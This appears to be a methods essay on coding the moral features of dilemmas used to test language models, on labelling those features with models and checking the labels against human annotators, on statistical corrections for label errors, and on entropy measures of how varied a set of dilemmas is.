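Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021), in *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, print the loadings from the American study. A loading shows how strongly a feature goes with a factor. Because Knutson and colleagues used uncorrelated factors, one can estimate the correlation between two features by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. For harm to others and illegality, this gives

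(0.803 × 0.737) + (0.009 × 0.115) + (0.473 × −0.288) ≈ 0.46.

The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Pair of features | Estimated correlation |
| --- | --- |
| norm violation and moral appropriateness | −0.94 |
| harm to others and norm violation | 0.83 |
| harm to others and benefit to others | −0.69 |
| illegality and norm violation | 0.67 |
| harm to others and emotional aversion | 0.63 |
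| premeditation and self-benefit | 0.60 |
| harm to others and illegality | 0.46 |
| harm to others and premeditation | 0.09 |

The top row is a reason to keep "violates a social norm" out of a codebook. Moral appropriateness is the raters' verdict on the act, so a label that matches it this closely is practically the verdict itself. At the other end, harm and premeditation are almost unrelated, which supports coding what someone intends separately from how much damage they do. (Premeditation is not the same as using harm as a means, so the support is indirect.)

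The three factors have held up fairly well. For *A Brief Assessment Tool*, 661 students each rated one of three subsets of 39 vignettes, and the same factors appeared in every subset, in both sexes and across political affiliations. Yazdanpanah and colleagues had 25 people in Tehran rate 150 of the vignettes, after a panel of psychiatrists excluded four as culturally incompatible. They found similar factors, except that the rating for how far a story involved other people no longer loaded clearly on any of them, and harm loaded almost as strongly on social affect (0.47) as on norm violation (0.54). They extracted the factors by a different method, so their loadings aren't directly comparable with the American ones.

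These correlations describe one collection of stories, though, and could differ in another. Knutson's vignettes are memories prompted by words like "honest" and "unfaithful", and most describe one act that was plainly kind or plainly unkind, so harm and benefit are near-opposites in them. In *footbridge*, the same act kills one person and saves five, so both are high. When the ratings of two features overlap, a researcher can't separate the features with the stories at hand, but might be able to with new stories written for that purpose.

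*Deciphering moral intuition* separated three features experimentally. The researchers varied whether the agent, the deed and the consequence in a low-stakes story were good or bad, and showed each participant all eight combinations. Each combination appeared equally often, so the three features were uncorrelated. Two of the study's measures, however, were redundant. Participants rated how acceptable the man's action was for them personally and for society, and the two ratings correlated at 0.94, so the researchers averaged them.

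Researchers also drop features for reasons other than overlap. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* dropped its label for the type of harm partly because two of the label's categories barely varied across its 135 Reddit dilemmas. This makes sense in a study of what predicts judgments, because a feature that barely varies can't predict much. In a measure of diversity, it would be a reason to keep the label, because low variation in a feature shows one way the dilemmas are alike.

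*A Brief Assessment Tool* also grouped its 117 vignettes by nine of the feature ratings, leaving out the verdict, and found six groups. A group of 25, labeled "prosocial", included one story whose narrator returned a wallet and another whose narrator bought food and clothes for a homeless man selling trinkets. Only five vignettes were both helpful and highly emotional, such as one about caring for a wife with cancer. Topic labels like "family" or "money" wouldn't have revealed that shortage.

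### Consent, legality, vulnerability and self-benefit

Each extra feature with two levels doubles the number of possible profiles, so a ninth feature needs a good justification. Self-benefit is the strongest candidate, and a study with room for nine features should include it. Christensen and colleagues found that people were more willing to kill when their own life was also at stake, and the effect depended on force and intention. Stories usually make clear whether the decision-maker stands to gain. Generated dilemmas may also be heavily skewed on this feature, since the narrator's own livelihood or standing is at risk in all four dilemmas that Hao and colleagues print in full.

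Legality is hard to code because laws vary by country and most dilemmas don't name one. Whether a nurse breaks the law by keeping quiet, for example, depends on where she works. Legality also correlates with other people's disapproval (0.67 with norm violation), though less with harm. It is best as an optional tag for dilemmas whose text mentions a law, which would still capture preferences such as some GPT models' tendency to spare law-abiding pedestrians.

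Vulnerability overlaps with stakes, because the same fall does more damage to a frail man of ninety than to a student. If the stakes label already accounts for his frailty, a vulnerability label counts part of the harm twice. But people may also think that children deserve special protection even when the injury would be no worse. *Controversy and Group Certainty* records vulnerability separately, as a yes-or-no question about everyone affected, which is easy enough to copy.

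Consent is the most serious omission. It can make the difference between an assault and a boxing match, and few features are more clearly relevant to ethics. However, none of the experiments described so far varies it, and most dilemmas about reporting colleagues or dividing medicine don't say what anyone agreed to, so coders would mark it "not stated" for nearly every dilemma in a typical set. Researchers studying medical treatment, sex or experiments on people should still include it, because the right answer in those dilemmas often depends on consent.

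### The Moral Decision Dataset

Aijaz, Batra and colleagues published the largest coded collection discussed here in 2025, as part of *Moral Compass*. They gathered posts from 28 Reddit forums where people ask whether they acted rightly or what they should do, removed unsuitable ones by hand, and kept 13,576. A language model then filled in 13 fields for each post. Besides a summary and a short name for the field of ethics involved, it recorded:

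| Field | Permitted values |
| --- | --- |
| Severity of the consequence | mild, moderate, significant |
| Utility of the consequence | good, bad, neutral |
| Duration of the consequence | short-term, long-term |
| Moral intention | good, bad, no intention |
| Moral decision | morally right, wrong, grey |
| Action, consequence | free text, under five words each |
| Active agent, passive agent | free text, under five words each |
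| Principles upheld, principles violated | free text, under five words each |

Aijaz and colleagues chose the fields with ethicists, starting from moral theory. They took the consequence fields from consequentialism, intention from deontology and principles from virtue ethics, though philosophers more often connect principles with deontology. They didn't require evidence that a field changes people's judgments. Their list differs from one based on psychology in having no field for the number of people affected, agency or role. Duration is the nearest field to reversibility, but it doesn't measure the same thing. A large debt may last for decades and still be repayable, while missing your father's last hour can't be undone.

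Relationship has no coded field either. It can appear only in the few words that name the two agents, so anyone who wanted to count the dilemmas about relatives would have to sort thousands of phrases like "my roommate" or "husband's sister". The omission also affects the scores that Aijaz and colleagues calculate. They rate an action by a weighted sum of its consequences, principles and intention, and one of their demonstrations is a trolley problem in which a doctor can save either his closest friend or his sworn enemy:

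| | Consequences (weight 0.2) | Principles (0.5) | Intention (0.3) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save the friend | −0.7 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.26 |
| Save the enemy | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.64 |

Most of the gap comes from the scores for intention. The algorithm classifies saving the enemy as morally wrong and saving the friend as morally grey, because the doctor is scored as having a bad intention when he saves his enemy. It is hard to see what is bad about that intention. More likely, whoever assigned the scores thought friendship mattered and had nowhere to record it except under intention. When a codebook has no field for something labelers care about, they tend to record it in a related field.

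Eight ethicists compared the model's work with reference answers on 32 cases, about one in every 424, and rated it from 1 to 5. Aijaz and colleagues say the experts' opinions aligned "relatively well" with the model's, but don't give agreement figures for individual fields. They acknowledge that so few cases may not represent the whole dataset. They also compared 1,000 cases with the top Reddit comments and report close agreement, but this comparison concerns the moral decision more than the features.

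A smaller, easily avoided problem is that the list of fields has three levels of severity, but the formal definition of the scoring algorithm has only mild and significant. Someone combining the two would have to decide how to treat every "moderate" case.

### A codebook for the eight features

The levels below follow the experiments in the earlier sections. A labeler first identifies the person an option would harm most, then codes the harm to that person. Every feature also has the level "not stated".

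| Feature | Levels | Decision rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakes | none, minor, serious, fatal | Take the worst harm that was possible when the choice was made. "Serious" means that it would disrupt the person's life for months or longer. Ignore blame. |
| Reversibility | repairable, permanent | Choose "permanent" if nobody could restore what the person lost. Money or an apology doesn't restore it unless money was the loss. |
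| Number affected | the number, or "group" if the text gives none | Count everyone the option would harm. Calculate ratios afterward from the counts for the two options. |
| Relationship to the victim | stranger, acquaintance, friend, family | Someone the decision-maker meets only by doing their job, such as a new patient, is a stranger. |
| Personal agency | lets it happen, causes it, uses bodily force | Choose "bodily force" only if the decision-maker's muscles directly move or strike the victim. |
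| Intention | side effect, means | Choose "means" only if the harm itself helps bring about the good result. |
| Role obligations | requires, forbids, pulls both ways, no relevant duty | Ask whether the decision-maker's position requires or forbids this option. Include duties that anyone would expect of the position. |
| Uncertainty | certain, possible | Give one label for the harm and one for the benefit. Follow the text, even if it seems implausible. |

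Applied to the first nurse story, the codebook gives two columns:

| Feature | Staying silent | Reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person harmed most | the patient | the colleague |
| Stakes | serious | serious |
| Reversibility | permanent | repairable |
| Number affected | 1 | 1 |
| Relationship to the victim | stranger | acquaintance |
| Personal agency | lets it happen | causes it |
| Intention | side effect | side effect |
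| Role obligations | forbids | requires |
| Uncertainty of harm | possible | possible |
| Uncertainty of benefit | possible | possible |

The stakes of reporting are the hardest to label. The label should be the same whatever the alternative is, but a labeler without a rule might well call losing a job minor because it seems so next to deafness. Losing a job disrupts most people's lives for months, so it should not be labeled minor.

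**One option or the whole dilemma.** Labels should describe each option separately, even though this doubles the work. A single profile for the nurse's dilemma would combine a permanent harm with a repairable one. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators similarly judged whether each option in 100 dilemmas adapted from *DailyDilemmas* was good, neutral or bad for the person described. The complications that Naphade and colleagues build into dilemmas also belong to options. For example, "irreversibility" means that one choice can't be undone while the other is to wait for more information.

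Emotional language is another reason to code the options separately. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites research in which vivid descriptions of direct harm made people more likely to refuse to cause harm, while dwelling on the suffering of victims in need of rescue made them more willing to act. A single label such as "highly emotional" would not distinguish between these opposite effects.

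*Controversy and Group Certainty* abandoned a field that allowed only one affected party, because an option can hurt more than one person. But allowing several labels for every feature can mix up the people affected. Suppose an option would kill a stranger and embarrass the decision-maker's brother. The labels "fatal" and "family" would both be correct, but a program counting profiles would record a dilemma about killing a brother. Coding the features of the person harmed most prevents this, because all the labels then describe the same person. Anyone else affected can go in a separate list, with their own relationship and stakes. If two people face equally bad harm, the labeler should code the one closer to the decision-maker and list the other.

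**Ordered or unordered levels.** Stakes have an obvious order. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* uses ordered levels for both severity and closeness, which works well for crimes between acquaintances and relatives. Ordering closeness works less well for disobedience or insults, where Earp and colleagues found that it predicts little, so the levels of relationship should be categories in a set with many such dilemmas. Intention and role obligations have no natural order. It is safer to treat the levels of agency as categories too, even though they may seem to run from letting harm happen to inflicting it by force, because the effect of force depends so much on intention.

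The boundaries between ordered levels need fixed definitions. To choose representative vignettes, *A Brief Assessment Tool* called a rating "high" if it was more than one standard deviation above the collection's average, and "low" if it was more than one below. This is fine for picking a varied subset but would fail as a codebook, because the levels would change with the collection. A broken leg would count as low harm in a collection where somebody nearly always dies, and as high harm in a collection about office manners. The two collections could then have the same distribution of labels despite very different levels of harm.

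**Missing information.** A labeler who must choose between "repairable" and "permanent" will choose one even if the story gives no clue. The Moral Decision Dataset has this problem with duration, since every consequence has to be short-term or long-term. (The "no intention" value in its intention field describes the agent and doesn't mark missing information.) Adding a "not stated" level makes the gaps visible, and a feature coded "not stated" in 60% of dilemmas can't support many conclusions. Labelers should still draw inferences that any reader would draw, such as that a death is permanent.

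The coding rules must also distinguish "not stated" from uncertainty. If the nurse knows that the patient might go deaf, the harm is possible. If the text never mentions what the overdose could do, the harm is "not stated", because the reader can't tell what the nurse knows.

### Features that change sides

Moral particularists would doubt the whole project of coding dilemmas by their morally relevant features. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. His examples are persuasive. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against a law that meddles in private life, it can be a reason to do it. Wiping a person's brow is considerate, but the fact that a torturer is sweating as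 he works gives nobody a reason to wipe his brow.

We can use the label "family" even if Dancy is right that it makes no sense to ask how much family weighs in general. The label records that the patient is the nurse's brother, and leaves open whether that is a reason to help him, a reason to let somebody else treat him, or neither. Dancy's objection applies more to fields like "principles violated" in the Moral Decision Dataset, because they record which way a consideration counts.

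Particularism does rule out judging a feature's effect only by its average across dilemmas. Suppose a model favors the decision-maker's relative in 80% of dilemmas where no duty stands in the way and in 20% of those where a job requires impartiality. If the set has equal numbers of both, the model favors relatives half the time and appears to give family no weight. The example is plausible, since McManus and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in how people judged helpers. The more often features switch between counting for and against an action, the more a researcher needs to see them in different combinations, and profiles show which combinations a set contains.

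The objection has a harder version. Defenders of moral principles can answer Dancy by adding conditions. For example, a promise is a reason to act unless the act is immoral or someone extracted the promise by force. Dancy replies that the list of conditions has no obvious end, and that the conditions aren't themselves reasons. The absence of force allows a promise to count as a reason, but doesn't itself count in favor of keeping it. No list of eight features could cover all such conditions. If the nurse's patient had volunteered for a trial of high doses, knowing that he might go deaf, the stakes, permanence and probability of the harm could all stay the same, but there would be much less to report.

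This part of the objection is right, and it means that two dilemmas with the same profile may still pose different moral problems. Researchers who rely on features often accept this. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) uses 60 scenarios about killing, breaking the law and deceiving, all of a type in which the moral status of the act depends heavily on context. Dancy himself allows that other cases can teach us what to look out for. On his view, if a feature mattered in one case, we can infer that it might matter in another, but not that it must. A codebook only needs to assume that its features might matter.

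### Features that nobody points out

Other critics accept that features matter but object that test dilemmas state them almost outright. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for a model and then testing it on the last 1%. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 37 used artificial dilemmas, 24 used staged everyday scenarios and only 14 used real-world cases (some used more than one kind). By their assessment, only one paper gave models raw information from which they had to pick out what mattered.

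An appendix to *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes how writers do that work. They leave out almost everything that has no moral significance, use loaded verbs like "steal" or "lie", and finish with a forced choice, as the nurse's story does. Readers also assume that a writer mentions only what is relevant, so they take whatever remains to matter.

In the conference version, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether this packaging helps models. They had six models and a group of lay people list the morally relevant features of 12 published vignettes, including some from *DailyDilemmas*. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four models did significantly better than the lay people and none did worse. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios with less loaded language and with the relevant features mixed in with irrelevant details. With 586 judges, three models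 did significantly worse than the lay people and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores imply that judges would prefer its list to a lay person's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

The drop is consistent with the criticism, but the clutter wasn't the only difference between the experiments. The second set of scenarios was also new, so it couldn't have been in the models' training data. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each vignette, which set a higher standard than an ordinary person's answers would. GPT-4o, which had rewritten the new scenarios, was among the three models that didn't fall significantly behind. All six models are now old.

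Stating the features plainly is mostly an advantage in a set meant to reveal how a model ranks values. If a nurse's notes mention an overdose among meal times and visitors' names, a model that misses it won't report it, and that will look like a choice to be loyal. Plain wording makes this misreading less likely. The drawback is that the results apply to people who describe their problem as clearly as a test writer does, and many people who ask a chatbot for advice don't.

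The codebook makes this problem worse, because features are easiest to label when the text spells them out. Researchers can avoid this by labeling a plain version of a dilemma and applying the same labels to a cluttered version. In the plain version, a nurse finds that a colleague gave ten times the prescribed dose. In the cluttered version, a page of notes lists 400 mg on the prescription and 4,000 mg on the chart, and nobody points out the difference. Both versions have the same profile. If a model reports the colleague in the first version but doesn't mention the dose in the second, it probably missed the error, so the omission isn't evidence that it favors loyalty over honesty.

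## Labelling features with language models and checking the labels

Each option gets nine labels under the codebook, including two for uncertainty. A set of 1,000 dilemmas with two options each therefore needs 18,000 labels. Few research teams can assign that many by hand, so teams have a language model apply the codebook, then compare a sample of its labels with labels assigned by people.

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* uses MoralMoments, a collection of 135 Reddit dilemmas. Because people wrote these posts, the study can show how well a model labels moral features, but not how varied generated dilemmas are.

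### Writing the prompt and combining the runs

The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna two separate tasks. The first was to rate the severity of each post from 1 to 7. They described the odd numbers in the prompt, and the model used the even ones for posts that fell in between.

| Rating | What is at stake |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | taste, etiquette or a mild annoyance that people soon forget |
| 3 | something real but limited, such as hurt feelings or a small sum of money |
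| 5 | something lasting, such as a lot of money or a damaged close relationship |
| 7 | something life-altering, such as someone's health or custody of a child |

The prompt also instructed the model not to guess at facts missing from the text. A post about refusing to let a parent with waiting children cut in line got a 1, and one about handing a sister's child over to protective services got a 7.

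In the second task, the model recorded who was affected by choosing any number of five groups: the author, family or partners, friends, regular contacts such as neighbors, and strangers. It also chose one of three answers about vulnerability: a child, another vulnerable person (someone elderly, ill or disabled), or nobody.

For both tasks, the researchers gave the model only the post, without the Reddit verdicts or their own participants' answers. If the input had shown that readers were split over a post, the model might have rated the post as more serious, and the researchers could have mistaken this for a real link between severity and disagreement. With generated dilemmas, it is also important to hide the levels specified in the writing prompt, because a labeler who sees that the prompt specified a permanent harm may find one in a story that doesn't have it.

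The researchers ran the model three times on each post, then averaged the severity ratings and used majority votes for the other labels, voting on each affected group separately. Averaging works for a numerical scale but not for named levels in a codebook, such as "minor" and "serious". Majority voting works for those, and a person can decide when the three runs give three different labels.

### The rubric that the researchers retired

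The earlier rubric had the model rate everything in a single response, including reversibility, the type of harm and how unequally the conflict affected people. The researchers stopped using it mainly because reversibility and other ratings largely tracked severity.

The overlap with severity may exist because the permanent harms in these posts really were the severe ones, which is plausible when the posts range from seating disputes to family estrangement. Or the model's overall impression of how bad a situation was may have influenced every rating, as happens in people with what psychologists call the halo effect. The researchers don't report the correlations or test which explanation is right.

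Someone who wants to keep reversibility can test whether the model confuses it with severity by requesting each label separately and adding a few stories that separate the two features, such as one about a small scar, which is minor but permanent. If the model calls the scar repairable because it is minor, the labelling is at fault. If it labels these stories correctly but reversibility still correlates with severity in the rest of the set, the features are confounded in the dilemmas themselves, and deleting one of the labels would hide a real weakness of the set.

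### Agreement between runs and agreement with people

The three runs agreed closely. The severity ratings had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.96, which means almost all of the variation came from differences between posts rather than between runs. The ratings were identical for 98 of the 135 posts and differed by one point for the other 37. For vulnerability, all three runs gave the same answer on 126 posts.

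To find out whether the labels were right, three people per task labeled a random sample of 50 posts, and the researchers took the majority answer as the standard. For severity, the annotators instead judged which of two posts was more serious, for 68 pairs. Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that matched the standard, and recall is the share of the standard's positive labels that the model found. F1 combines them:

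F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Label | Model's precision | Model's recall | Model's F1 | Average person's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affected party | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Any vulnerable person | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| A child | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| More serious of two posts | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The model was as good as a person at identifying who was affected, but much worse at judging whether anyone was vulnerable. The reported rates fit a sample in which people found a vulnerable person in 15 posts, and the model flagged all 15 but also wrongly flagged another 12.

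More runs would not have fixed this, because a model that flags every post mentioning a child will do so each time, and its runs will agree perfectly. That may have happened here, since the model recorded a child as affected in the post about cutting in line, where the children risked only a longer wait. Agreement between runs shows only that chance variation in the model's output has little effect on the labels. Poor agreement is still a useful warning, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats reliability as a prerequisite for validity.

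Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found a more extreme gap. They had a model read 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI and rate how concerned each organization was about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly (ICC above 0.99), but the ratings barely correlated with the same organizations' survey answers (0.03 to 0.18). The model may have read the texts correctly, because organizations can express more or less concern in public than in a survey, but its consistent ratings were still a poor measure of the survey answers.

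The human check of severity in MoralMoments is also limited because it compares pairs of posts, which tests whether the model orders them correctly but not whether it gives them the right levels. If the model rated every post one point too high, it would do just as well on the pairs, but too many posts would count as serious. A study that reports the share of dilemmas at each level needs to check the model's levels against levels assigned by people.

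### When people and the model disagree

When a model's label doesn't match a human's, either label may be wrong, or the text and the coding rule may allow more than one reasonable answer (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 2026). The paper recommends checking whether people disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the model, and about the same texts.

In MoralMoments, people did disagree about vulnerability. One annotator had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1.00, which fits flagging 24 posts, nearly as many as the model did. Another found only two-thirds of the 15. The annotators' F1 scores are also somewhat inflated, because each person's own vote helped decide the majority. The labelling rule is probably unclear. For example, the nurse's patient is ill, so he fits the prompt's definition of a vulnerable person, but some coders would reserve the label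 for people who can't look after themselves.

The remedy is to make the rule more precise and test it on new dilemmas, not only on the ones that revealed the problem. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) reports that a change to a prompt for labeling products seemed to help on a small validation sample but failed on the full dataset. The model's repeated labels in that study also matched 99% of the time.

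Human annotators should not see the model's labels, since they may otherwise just approve them. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), a model rated the moral intensity of various acts on five levels, and three people then rated the acts on forms that left out the existing labels and the tested models' outputs. The model's rating matched the human median for 18 of the 20 acts that served as reference points. The researchers then repeated an affected comparison with the human ratings, and again without the two mismatched acts, to see whether those acts had influenced the result.

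Some researchers compare a model's labels with those of another program instead. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found this in 12 of the papers it reviewed, and notes that agreement means little if nobody has validated the other program either.

### When one model writes and labels the dilemmas

A model that both writes and labels the dilemmas may make the same mistake twice. GPT-4 often confused means with side effects when it wrote stories for OffTheRails. If it had also labeled them, it might have labeled a harm as a means because that was what it was supposed to write. The counts would then have shown an even split between means and side effects, even though the stories weren't evenly split.

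Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured a similar problem in tests with right answers. They had seven models write questions and answer keys, then take the tests. Relative to the average score of all seven, models did better on their own tests than on human-made ones, by an average of about 10% of that score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. They attribute 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answer keys, because a model tends to repeat the same error when it takes the test. Familiar topics and writing style mattered much less.

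An obvious and inexpensive precaution is to have a different model do the labeling, but this may not help much, because models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. One pair from different companies, with no known connection, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so a stronger second labeler could be less independent than a weaker one.

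*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) compared a model's ratings of its own text with another model's ratings of the same text. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers, each meant to express a given rating from 1 to 5, and then rated them without being told the target. Its errors varied about a quarter as much as those of a method based on embeddings, and its ratings tended to be too low. GPT-4o's errors on the same texts varied almost as little as Claude's, so the low variation doesn't seem to come from a model rating its own work.

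The same experiment shows why the level requested in a writing prompt can't replace a label. Claude's ratings matched the intended rating for only 73% of the texts it had written, compared with 87% of the texts written by people. Either Claude's texts often didn't match the requested level or they were harder to rate, and someone has to read them to find out which.

Studies of whether models prefer their own writing are less worrying. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favored their own text, 9 favored other models' text, and 3 did neither. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models favored model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. But these studies don't test whether a model misunderstands "means", and the best safeguard against that is still a sample of generated dilemmas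 labeled by people.

### Correcting a count

The model flagged 46% of the MoralMoments posts as involving a vulnerable person. Since only 56% of its flags were right in the human-labeled sample, and it missed nobody, a better estimate of the true share is

share flagged × precision ÷ recall = 0.46 × 0.56 ÷ 1.00 ≈ 0.26.

Multiplying by precision removes the false positives, and dividing by recall adds back the cases the model missed. The correction reduces the share from nearly half the posts to about a quarter.

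The estimate of 26% is uncertain because precision was measured on only 27 flagged posts. If 15 of those were right, a 95% interval for precision runs from about 0.37 to 0.72, which gives a corrected share between 17% and 33%. The real range is slightly narrower, since people have already read a good part of the set. The recall of 1.00 was measured on even fewer posts. A model that finds 90% of vulnerable people would find all 15 in a sample about one time in five. With 90% recall, the corrected share would be 29%.

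In a set this small, the researchers could remove most of the uncertainty by having people read the other 35 or so flagged posts. For larger sets, they should report an interval along with the corrected figure. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows how wide such an interval can be. The study had 48 human-checked items for each of two experimental conditions. Correcting the labels reduced the difference between the conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The study also accounted for the chance that a measured recall of 1 was partly luck.

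Precision depends on how common the feature is, so a researcher can't assume that the figure of 0.56 holds for a new set of dilemmas. In the MoralMoments sample, the model wrongly flagged about 34% of the posts with no vulnerable person. Suppose it has the same error rates on a generated set in which only 5% of dilemmas involve a vulnerable person. It would flag about 38% of the set, and multiplying that by 0.56 would give an estimate of 21%, about four times the true share.

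A formula by Rogan and Gladen avoids this by using specificity, the share of negative cases that the model correctly leaves unflagged (here about 0.66). As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives it,

corrected share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (specificity + recall − 1).

For the generated set, the formula returns the correct 5%. But it assumes that the model makes errors at the same rates in both sets, which is doubtful when one contains rambling Reddit posts and the other tidy generated stories. The formula also becomes unstable if the model is a poor labeler. If recall and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of two percentage points in the share flagged becomes an error of ten points in the result. Having people label a new random sample from each set is safer.

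### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Researchers who have a random sample of human labels can use it to correct other estimates too, such as averages and regression coefficients. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method that gives valid confidence intervals however good or bad the model's labels are. For a share, the estimate is

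model's share in the full set + (human share in the sample − model's share in the sample).

In MoralMoments, this gives 0.46 + (0.30 − 0.54) = 0.22, or 22%. The human-labelled sample alone would give 15 out of 50, or 30%. The model flagged 54% of the posts in the sample but only 46% of the full set, so vulnerable people are probably somewhat more common in the sample. The three estimates (22%, 26% and 30%) differ because the methods adjust for this to different degrees.

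*PPI++* (2023) refines the method because, when the model labels poorly, the original can give wider intervals than the human labels would alone. The refined version starts from the human share and adds only a fraction of the difference between the model's two shares:

human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the full set − model's share in the sample)

The estimate does not use the model when λ is 0, and setting λ to 1 gives the original method. The best λ minimizes the estimate's variance and is about 0.56 for these posts. The resulting estimate is 0.30 + 0.56 × (0.46 − 0.54) ≈ 0.26, which matches the result of correcting by precision and recall.

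**Design-based supervised learning.** The method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) corrects the label of each dilemma that people have read, and gives more weight to dilemmas that were less likely to be chosen. Suppose people read one dilemma in five, and in one of them the model has wrongly labeled the victim as family. Counting "family" as 1 and anything else as 0, the corrected value is

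1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.2 = −4.

This value makes the total right, although it looks absurd for a single dilemma. The dilemma represents itself and four unread ones with the same error. Those four keep their uncorrected values of 1, so the five values sum to −4 + 4 = 0.

With this method, people can read some kinds of dilemma more often than others, as long as every dilemma has a known chance of being chosen. This helps when a level is rare. If only 2% of dilemmas involve bodily force, a random sample of 200 would contain about four of them, which is too few to judge that label. Researchers could instead have people read every dilemma that the model labels "bodily force" and one in ten of the others.

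Neither method corrects the labels of dilemmas that no person has read. Either method can estimate that 26% of a set involves a vulnerable person, but it can't identify which dilemmas those are. Deleting near-duplicates or finding a dilemma with a particular profile still depends on the individual labels.

Errors also accumulate across a profile. If each of eight labels is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 66% of profiles (0.95⁸) are entirely right. In a set of a hundred stories like the gas fitter's, all with the same true profile, about 34 would appear to have a different one. Random labeling errors can therefore make a repetitive set look varied. Consistent errors can hide real variety, for example if a model labels every colleague as a stranger.

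### Wrong conclusions from good labels

Even fairly accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions when researchers use them to compare groups. Suppose a model under test favors the decision-maker's relatives 30 percentage points more often than strangers, and a labeler swaps "family" and "stranger" in a fifth of each group. If the groups are the same size, a fifth of the cases under each label belong to the other group, and the measured difference shrinks to 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. In a small set of dilemmas, the real effect could then look like chance.

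Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such mistakes happen. They had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science studies, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels.

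Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about half the time. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. With labels from GPT-4o, the researchers found a difference where there was none in 26% of cases, missed a real one in 32%, and got the direction wrong in 4%.

High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't remove it. In one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. The risk was no lower on tasks where people agreed with each other. It was greatest for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%.

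Baumann and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the risk. The false positive rate was around 10% when they used 100 human labels and no model labels, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false positives, but the rate at which they missed real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model.

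These figures probably overstate the risk for a current model with a good codebook. The tested models are old, and Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the significance threshold, even when the estimates were close. They also treated human labels as error-free after removing texts that annotators disagreed on. But choosing among prompts can produce false positives with any model. By picking among the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, and for 70% using only the seven best models. Anyone who compares two sets of dilemmas should therefore settle on the model and the prompt before seeing which set comes out more varied.

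## Calculating how varied a set is

Once a set is labeled, measuring its variety is mostly counting. A bar chart is enough for one feature, but the codebook's nine labels form 36 pairs, and comparing sets by eye soon becomes unreliable. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below use the labels of one option per dilemma, except where both options matter.

### One feature

Suppose the stakes are serious in 70% of a set's dilemmas, fatal in 20%, minor in 7% and none in 3%. All four levels appear, but the set is clearly less varied than one with a quarter of its dilemmas at each level. Shannon entropy measures this by how hard it is to guess the level of a dilemma picked at random. If pᵢ is the share of dilemmas at level i, then

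H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.186 + 0.105 = 0.863.

H is 0 if every dilemma has the same level, and ln 4, or about 1.386, if all four levels are equally common. The effective number of levels, exp(H), is easier to interpret. Here it is 2.37 out of 4. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes this as the number of types in a perfectly balanced collection that is equally diverse. In *MoReBench*, an AI advises someone in 58.6% of the scenarios and makes the decision itself in the other 41.4%. This gives 1.97 effective levels out of 2, an almost even split.

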